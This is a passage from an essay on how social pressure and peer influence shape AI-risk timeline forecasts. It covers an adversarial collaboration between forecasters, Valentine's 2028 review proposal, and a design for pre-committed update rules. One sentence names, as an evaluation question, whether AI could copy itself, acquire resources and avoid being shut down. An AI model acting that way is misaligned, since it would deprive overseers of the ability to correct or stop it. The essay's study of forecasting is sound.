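By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. This is fairly good evidence that the disagreement wasn't just due to ignorance of those arguments. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

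The result most relevant to social influence is that, among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. By participants' own account, if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. If the typical superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI, the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1%, ten times the original. By comparison, the best question for bringing the two sides together was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

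They thought people would follow their peers mainly because when someone they trust changes their mind, it suggests new information, and only secondarily to fit in. That seems likely, but the study couldn't separate the two. Researchers could do so by asking participants what they would think if their peers changed their minds for reasons the participants had already heard and rejected. Participants who would still follow their peers are relying on something other than new arguments.

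The lack of convergence is weak evidence of bias. The institute chose people because they held strong opposing views, so many were unlikely to switch sides. The groups also began from different assumptions: the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought that when a more intelligent species arrives, it often goes badly for the others. Temperament may matter as well. According to a forum summary of the project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

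Scholars in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said the answer was complicated.

Nobody has run an adversarial collaboration on whether social pressure distorts timelines. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) could serve as a model. Researchers with rival theories about politics and stubbornness agreed on their analysis in advance, then tested how well 6,181 Americans changed their beliefs in response to evidence. Critics and members of the movement could do the same with people from the movement, machine learning departments and economics departments. They would have to agree beforehand on what each result would mean, which might be the most useful part.

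### Valentine's review in January 2028

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine suggested a simpler test for the whole movement. If January 2028 came and the situation felt basically the same as in mid-2025, members should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. People make such decisions better before they have a loss to explain away.

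Most forecasts put AGI later than 2027, as Oliver Habryka pointed out, so its failure to arrive that year would barely count against them. Suppose one member gives AGI a 10% chance by January 2028 and a 40% chance by the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by January 2028, the second figure should fall only to (40 − 10) / 90, or 33%. If another member began with 50% and 75% for the same dates, their second figure should fall much further, to (75 − 50) / 50, or 50%.

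This arithmetic covers only the absence of AGI itself. One commenter noted that members should also lower their estimates if they don't see the warning signs they expected. But another said that their models of AI doom and of AI fizzling out made many of the same predictions for the next few years, so 2028 would be a terrible time to choose between them. A third preferred 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power should have slowed by about 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the world by then.

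The other problem is that "basically like it does today" is vague, and Valentine admitted that he couldn't define it precisely. If it refers to what AI can do, the condition has probably failed already, since METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. But Valentine was thinking of a world that keeps *seeming* more dangerous without disaster arriving, and January 2028 could easily meet that description. One critic predicted that both sides would feel vindicated, because Valentine would think that rationalists never change their minds, and the rationalists would say that they had never expected AGI by 2028.

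Valentine largely conceded the point about dates. He had thought people were making predictions that events could soon prove wrong, but concluded, "Turns out, approximately nope." He also told commenters that they were listing what would lengthen their timelines, while he wanted to know what would reveal that distress was driving the talk of doom. He agreed that waiting for dates to pass was a slow and noisy way to find out.

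His proposal is still better than no review, and committing in advance is sound. But it combines three questions: when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and whether members are upset for other reasons. A quiet year is mainly evidence about the first.

### Writing a better rule

One of Valentine's commenters had already written most of a better rule. If AI hadn't produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, the commenter's probability that current methods would scale to superintelligence would drop from about 80% to about 70%. The rule includes an observation, a date and an amount, but the commenter didn't define "groundbreaking" or say how much the estimate would rise if such a paper did appear. That second amount turned out to be needed, because AI has since produced important new mathematics. If the commenter thought the chance of such a paper was 50%, seeing one should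 raise the estimate to about 90%.

A group that wanted to review its timelines in January 2028 could agree on something like this now:

1. Thirty members privately record their probability that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist by the end of 2030. Suppose the average is 50%.
2. They also record what they will say after seeing the latest independent estimate of how fast a leading AI company is progressing, compared with its historical rate.
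3. An outsider whom they choose now decides which result applies, and which substitute to use if nobody has published an estimate.
4. In January 2028, they record new probabilities privately before discussing them.

| Pace of progress | Chance of this result | Promised probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 times the historical rate | 30% | 35% |
| 1.5 to 3 times | 40% | 50% |
| Above 3 times | 30% | 65% |

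The promised probabilities average 50%, the group's present figure. Members could add other observations that Valentine's commenters suggested, such as whether companies have started building five-gigawatt AI training systems, or whether AI can learn on the job by changing its own weights. They should record a separate number for how dangerous they think AGI would be. To address Valentine's own question, they could fill in a mood questionnaire at the same time.

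The group should also state in the rule what it will do. It might promise to move a quarter of its budget to slower projects if the average falls below 40%, and to more urgent ones if it rises above 60%. Otherwise members could change their numbers and carry on as before.

AI Futures Project already comes close to this. It reviews its forecasts several times a year, and it introduced its early 2026 update by writing "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" It would also need to commit in advance to how much it would update.

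Suppose progress is slow, and members who had promised to lower their probability of early AGI to 35% in that case say 47% instead. They may be protecting a belief that their friends share, or they may have seen other evidence for early AGI since then. The group can tell which more easily if some outsiders, such as economists, make similar promises at the start. If the outsiders see the same news and keep their promises while the members don't, the members should have to name the evidence that led them to break theirs.
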